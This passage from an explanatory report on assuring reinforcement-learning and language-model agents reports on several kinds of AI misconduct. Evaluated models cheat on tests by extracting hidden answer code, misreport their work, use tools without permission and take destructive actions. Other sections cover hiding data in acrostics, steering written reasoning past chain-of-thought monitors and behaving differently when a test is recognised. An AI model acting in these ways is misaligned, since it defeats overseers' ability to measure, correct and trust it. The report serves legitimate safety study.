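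EASA says that the assessment effort should match the risk and how much people rely on the system, and that a tool whose outputs someone else fully checks may need no qualification. This is reasonable, because a robot vacuum cleaner does not need the assessment that a surgical robot does. But someone has to judge the risk before doing the work that would reveal it.

A long list also encourages box-ticking. In the SAFE-RL table, for example, an incomplete answer has a tick beside it, even though the developers were trying to be candid. A company with a release date has stronger reasons to accept a weak answer. EASA advises authorities to consider its themes together rather than as separate checklists, but this advice is hard to enforce. The hidden verification plan in AMLAS-RL is a better protection, because developers cannot tailor their answers to a test they have not seen. It also helps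 to decide in advance which results would stop the release, because an assessment that could not stop it is only a formality.

Some researchers want to express the strength of a whole safety case as a number. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes a way to calculate confidence values for a safety case about a vision component and link them to evidence from the component's operation. A number would help an operator weigh the remaining risk against the benefits, which is hard to do with a set of unconnected findings.

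Overall confidence in a safety case depends heavily on how the doubts about its claims are related. Suppose the case needs ten claims to be true, and the assessor is 95 per cent confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten claims are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. That chance rises to 95 per cent if all ten would fail together, for example because they rely on the same faulty simulator, and falls to 50 per cent if no two would ever fail together. Test results rarely show which case is closest to the truth. Some evidence, such as a hazard study or an interview with operators, does not come with a probability at all.

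An assessor can still report failure rates where the evidence supports them, name the assumptions that several claims share, and present the final decision as a judgement that others can dispute. Two competent assessors may then disagree, which is a fair objection to this approach. Calculating a single figure would not settle their disagreement, and would make it harder to see because it would lie in the assumptions behind the figure.

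### Hazards that nobody listed

An assessor who only checks a policy against a list of safety requirements can miss hazards that nobody thought to list. Imrie and colleagues imagine that their vehicle has learned always to drive in reverse. It could meet all three safety requirements and still damage its cargo, depending on how it carries the goods. AMLAS-RL does not solve this problem, because it assumes that the safety requirements from the first stage are correct and leaves the evidence for them to the wider safety case.

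Some methods can find problems without a list of what to look for. Watching a few whole episodes would reveal the reversing vehicle at once, as it would have revealed the racing boat's circling. People who will work near a robot may know about hazards that its designers have never seen, such as a door that staff wedge open in summer. Investigators can use logs of complete sequences to trace a strange failure back to its start.

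Developers can also release a policy on a small scale first. This matters more as simulation improves. Whittlestone and colleagues warn that companies may come to train agents in private and release them only at the end, so the public sees fewer warning signs. A trial with five robots in one building can provide some of those warning signs, as long as any failure is small enough to fix. If the first serious failure could kill many people, a small trial offers much less protection, and the operator needs a safeguard that works whatever the policy does.

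## Language-model agents trained with reinforcement learning

The policies in the earlier experiments steer satellites, robots and game characters, but some of the most widely used policies act by writing text. A *language model* is a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Developers train many of these models further by reinforcement learning to carry out tasks such as fixing software. A model doing such a task is called a *language-model agent*.

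### Text and tool calls as actions

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, describe such an agent as a policy in the ordinary sense:

$$h_t=u(h_{t-1},x_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad a_t=\pi(h_t,x_t)$$

Here x_t is the latest observation, such as a web page, converted into a form the model can read. The history h_t records the episode so far, and the rule u updates it at every step. The action a_t may be a message to the user or a *tool call*, which is text that another program carries out, for example by clicking a link or running a command.

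Part of the training rewards an agent for completing tasks. In a simple version, a coding agent earns 1 if its program passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise, and training makes the text that led to a pass more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's most capable released model, says the company's models are also trained through reinforcement learning to write a *chain of thought*. This is text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts.

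Because these models learn language first, an operator can restrict them with written instructions. InnoCube's builders had to add a penalty and train for another billion steps to limit the satellite's spin. By contrast, OpenAI describes an experiment in which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) changed GPT-6 Astra's behaviour by editing its instructions. The agent worked on simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the agent attacked simulated outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is still about 1.3 per cent in that case, and the operator has to think of the restriction in advance.

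An assessor can also read the agent's reasoning and ask it what it did, which is impossible with a robot arm. But the tasks are far more open-ended: Gross and Spieker could check their taxi in all 206 states, while nobody can list every web page, file and request that a language-model agent may encounter. These agents can also recognise that they are probably being tested.

### One policy, several scores

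METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the time a person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

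| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails at three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the tester discards those runs, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The same runs can therefore put its time horizon below, at or above 16 hours, depending only on how the tester scores cheating.

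METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several informative long tasks, so the range extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, which makes sense for a customer who wants the task done properly. But this may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. The amount of cheating is also an important result for a safety assessor, and none of the three time horizons measures it.

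The program around a model can matter as much as the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two *harnesses*, programs that pass observations to the model and carry out its actions. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning state between requests and condenses long histories. Some of the scores were as follows:

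| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize publishes both sets of results because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely quoted comparison, 99.9 per cent for Astra against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed results from the two. With the Standard harness for both models, Astra's score was about eight times as high as Sol's, not thirteen. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already shown how much the harness matters.

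An assessor therefore has to test the model in the harness its users will have. The stronger set-up here, which uses the Provider Adapter, is also harder for outsiders to inspect, because ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning state that the adapter preserves.

### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's chain of thought can resolve ambiguities in its behavior. A model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge may lack the knowledge, or it may be *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming). The wrong answers look the same in both cases, but the chain of thought may show which is happening.

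A model's chain of thought is good evidence only if the model needs to write it to do the task and has not learned to shape it for a reader. Developers could destroy this evidence by penalising suspicious reasoning in training, because the model might learn to omit this reasoning without changing its behaviour. METR credits OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought.

To measure how much the text reveals, OpenAI has a second model act as a monitor and answer a question about what the first one did, such as whether it cheated on a coding task. The score depends on how many real cases the monitor catches and how many innocent ones it clears:

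$$g^2=\text{share of real cases caught}\times\text{share of innocent cases cleared}$$

A monitor that catches 90 per cent and clears 80 per cent scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

Averaged over these tests, monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. Monitors that saw only the actions did better on Astra, but this did not always mean that Astra was more open. In one task, both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it usually hid them in conspicuous coded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

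Astra can also control how it writes its reasoning. OpenAI gave the models problems along with instructions about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and still answered correctly. The question tested historical recall, so it probably required little reasoning, but a reader of the text would have learned nothing about how the model reached its answer.

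AISI found that Astra can do much more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. On competition mathematics, Astra's time horizon without written reasoning was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warned that the 30.9-minute figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

Written reasoning still has some value for monitoring despite these abilities. OpenAI asked both models to solve a hard mathematics problem secretly while working on a software task, and neither could do it without a monitor noticing. The company concludes that Astra cannot yet hide long reasoning inside innocent text. In a simulated attack, the model wrote much less when told that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but a monitor that also saw its actions caught every successful attack. Written reasoning would therefore probably reveal a harmful plan that takes many steps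 to work out, but it might not reveal a simple harmful act.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which the company published with the model, acknowledges that models like Astra could evade monitors that read their reasoning, although most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to do so. It commits the company to preserving written reasoning as a safeguard and calls for auditing methods that do not depend on it. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers had already co-authored a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought valuable but "fragile".

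Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses *looped transformers*, which pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their work without writing it down. Some outside experts are more worried about later models, because they fear other companies will take the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI is fairly confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its text, but has not found the cause.

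### Reading activations instead of text

If the text becomes less informative, assessors could turn to probes and sparse autoencoders, which researchers have used on game and robot policies. Aghzal and colleagues tried them on a common failure of web agents, in which the agent chooses an action that the page does not offer. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small public model, tasks on live websites and listed the available actions at each step. Of the agent's 2,071 actions, 32.6 per cent were not on the list. It often tried to use a search box that did not exist.

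Before the model began its answer, a probe predicted whether it would invent an action, with an AUROC of 0.80. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction corrected 85 per cent of the invented actions but made 7 per cent of the valid ones wrong. If those rates held for the whole set, the share of wrong actions would fall from about a third to about a tenth.

This looks useful as a safeguard but is weak as an explanation, because the push lost much of its effect when the researchers slightly changed how they listed the actions. Adjusting the parts of the network that seemed most responsible fixed at most 8.9 per cent of the mistakes, and ready-made sparse autoencoders yielded no interpretable features that guided them. Aghzal and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the task. An agent's history grows with every step, so researchers can rarely find two moments that differ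 in only one respect. Wang and colleagues could make that kind of comparison in KataGo when they broke its ring with a single stone.

Developers have still learned things from a model's activations that its text does not show. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the network's internals indicated that the model represents these actions as transgressions while it takes them. If that is right, the model already recognises the rule it is breaking, and explaining the rule more clearly may not help much.

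### Agents that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model with this awareness may behave better in a test than in use. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the share of cases in which a model expressed such awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run.

Newer models mention being tested more often in some evaluations. OpenAI gave Apollo Research three days to look for deception and sabotage in a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra. At a high reasoning setting, the model mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, it did so in 50.6 per cent. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial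 evidence about Astra in either direction, because the model showed awareness of being tested and the testing period was short.

A simple formula shows how far awareness can distort a result. If e is the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, the measured failure rate is

$$F_{\text{test}}=e\,f_{\text{aware}}+(1-e)\,f_{\text{unaware}}$$

If Astra recognised the test in half of the 10,000 runs and never falsified a label in those, its failure rate in the other half would be 0.34 per cent, twice the measured rate but still about a hundredth of Sol's. If it recognised the test in 99 per cent of runs, the failure rate in the rest could be 17 per cent. The comparison with Sol is therefore fairly convincing if models write down most of their suspicions that they are being tested, and much less so if they do not.

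Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 does not always say when it is aware of being tested. When the company suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, according to Anthropic's report, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*. This is better evidence than a count of the model's remarks about being tested, because it measures how much the awareness changes behaviour.

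Another remedy is to make the test hard to distinguish from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to AI agents. It kept each conversation up to the final turn and had Astra and Sol each write a new ending, while another language model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then graded the endings and gave Astra 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, and Sol 73.

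Chance is very unlikely to explain that difference. Awareness could explain part of it, since Astra's reasoning showed signs of awareness in 9.6 per cent of cases and Sol's in 2.8 per cent. However, when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer flags than Sol. The monitor is a more serious concern, because OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, and its other tests found that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating text. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor failed to detect.

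A model can also wrongly believe it is being tested, so even an agent that attacks only targets it believes are simulated can do real damage. AISI ran its hacking exercises in a simulated environment, and Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. AISI does not yet know how much this influenced the attacks. It notes that in earlier, real security incidents, models from other companies had described parts of their environment as simulated before taking actions beyond their instructions.

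METR finds GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating reassuring in one respect, because a developer that catches obvious misbehaviour would probably also catch worse kinds. If later models misbehave much less, METR might become more concerned, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. Taken too far, this argument would make every possible result alarming. METR argues that assessors need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether a model has improved or has learned to hide its misbehaviour, and that testing a finished model before release cannot show which has happened.

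### What two companies' system cards cover

A *system card* is a report that a developer publishes about a model's abilities, risks and safeguards, usually at release. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic (2026) published in February, covers safeguards, honesty, users' wellbeing and dangerous capabilities. It also broadly assesses the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. The topics include reward hacking, the ability to sabotage work, evaluation awareness and the model's own welfare. The card for GPT-6 Astra covers many of the same topics, including harmful requests, resistance to manipulation, deception, and biological and cyber capabilities. It also examines in detail how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning.

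Anthropic includes interpretability in its alignment assessment. For Opus 4.6, it used sparse autoencoders, graphs that trace how parts of the network contribute to an output, and *activation oracles*, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The alignment tests in OpenAI's card rely mainly on actions and written reasoning, and the card lists activation-based monitoring as under investigation.

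OpenAI's card gives results from AISI, Apollo and other outside testers, including SecureBio for biology, Irregular for hacking, and Gray Swan for attacks that hide instructions in documents or web pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, includes findings from Eleos AI Research, which studies the welfare of AI systems.

Outside testing is limited by the access testers get. AISI did not have time to test whether Astra evades monitors while carrying out tasks. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its report. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

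Both companies also revise their cards, much as Gilbert and colleagues propose for Reward Reports. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had described the alignment risk as "low", whereas the detailed section described it as "very low". Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. People who read only the first version missed this important qualification.

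### A release that testing stopped

OpenAI planned to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. According to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026), the company expected it to be much better at working without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". She also mentioned how the model described its work to users. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that the model had tried to use a tool or service without proper permission and was more inclined to mislead people about what it had done.

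The decision shows that tests before release can have real consequences, even when a company has a strong commercial reason to go ahead. It leaves open how many faults such tests miss. OpenAI also chose the tests itself and set the standard for passing them.

Origo reports that some safety measures had got worse again after improving with GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that comparison with earlier models played a part. Such comparisons help to spot a decline, but they can make a poor result look good. One of OpenAI's tests measured how often an agent tried to get around a barrier it should have respected, such as a refusal of access. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19 per cent. That is a large improvement, but Astra would still fail if the limit were 5 per cent. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and the test ran without the released product's safeguards, so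 a 19 per cent failure rate does not by itself mean that OpenAI should have withheld Astra.

OpenAI may train the shelved model further. Brown and Young's maze agents kept preferences from their first goal after training on a second, so it would be sensible to test any successor specifically for the faults that led OpenAI to shelve this one.

Withholding a model from the public does not remove the risks of developing it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on difficult hacking exercises in an evaluation. OpenAI has since isolated its models more strictly, extended monitoring to training and evaluation, and required a model to pass alignment tests before wider use inside the company. It has also proposed safety cases for training runs. Because the finished policy does not exist yet, such a case would have to rely on tests of earlier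 checkpoints and on evidence that the surrounding safeguards will hold if the new policy behaves worse than those checkpoints did.
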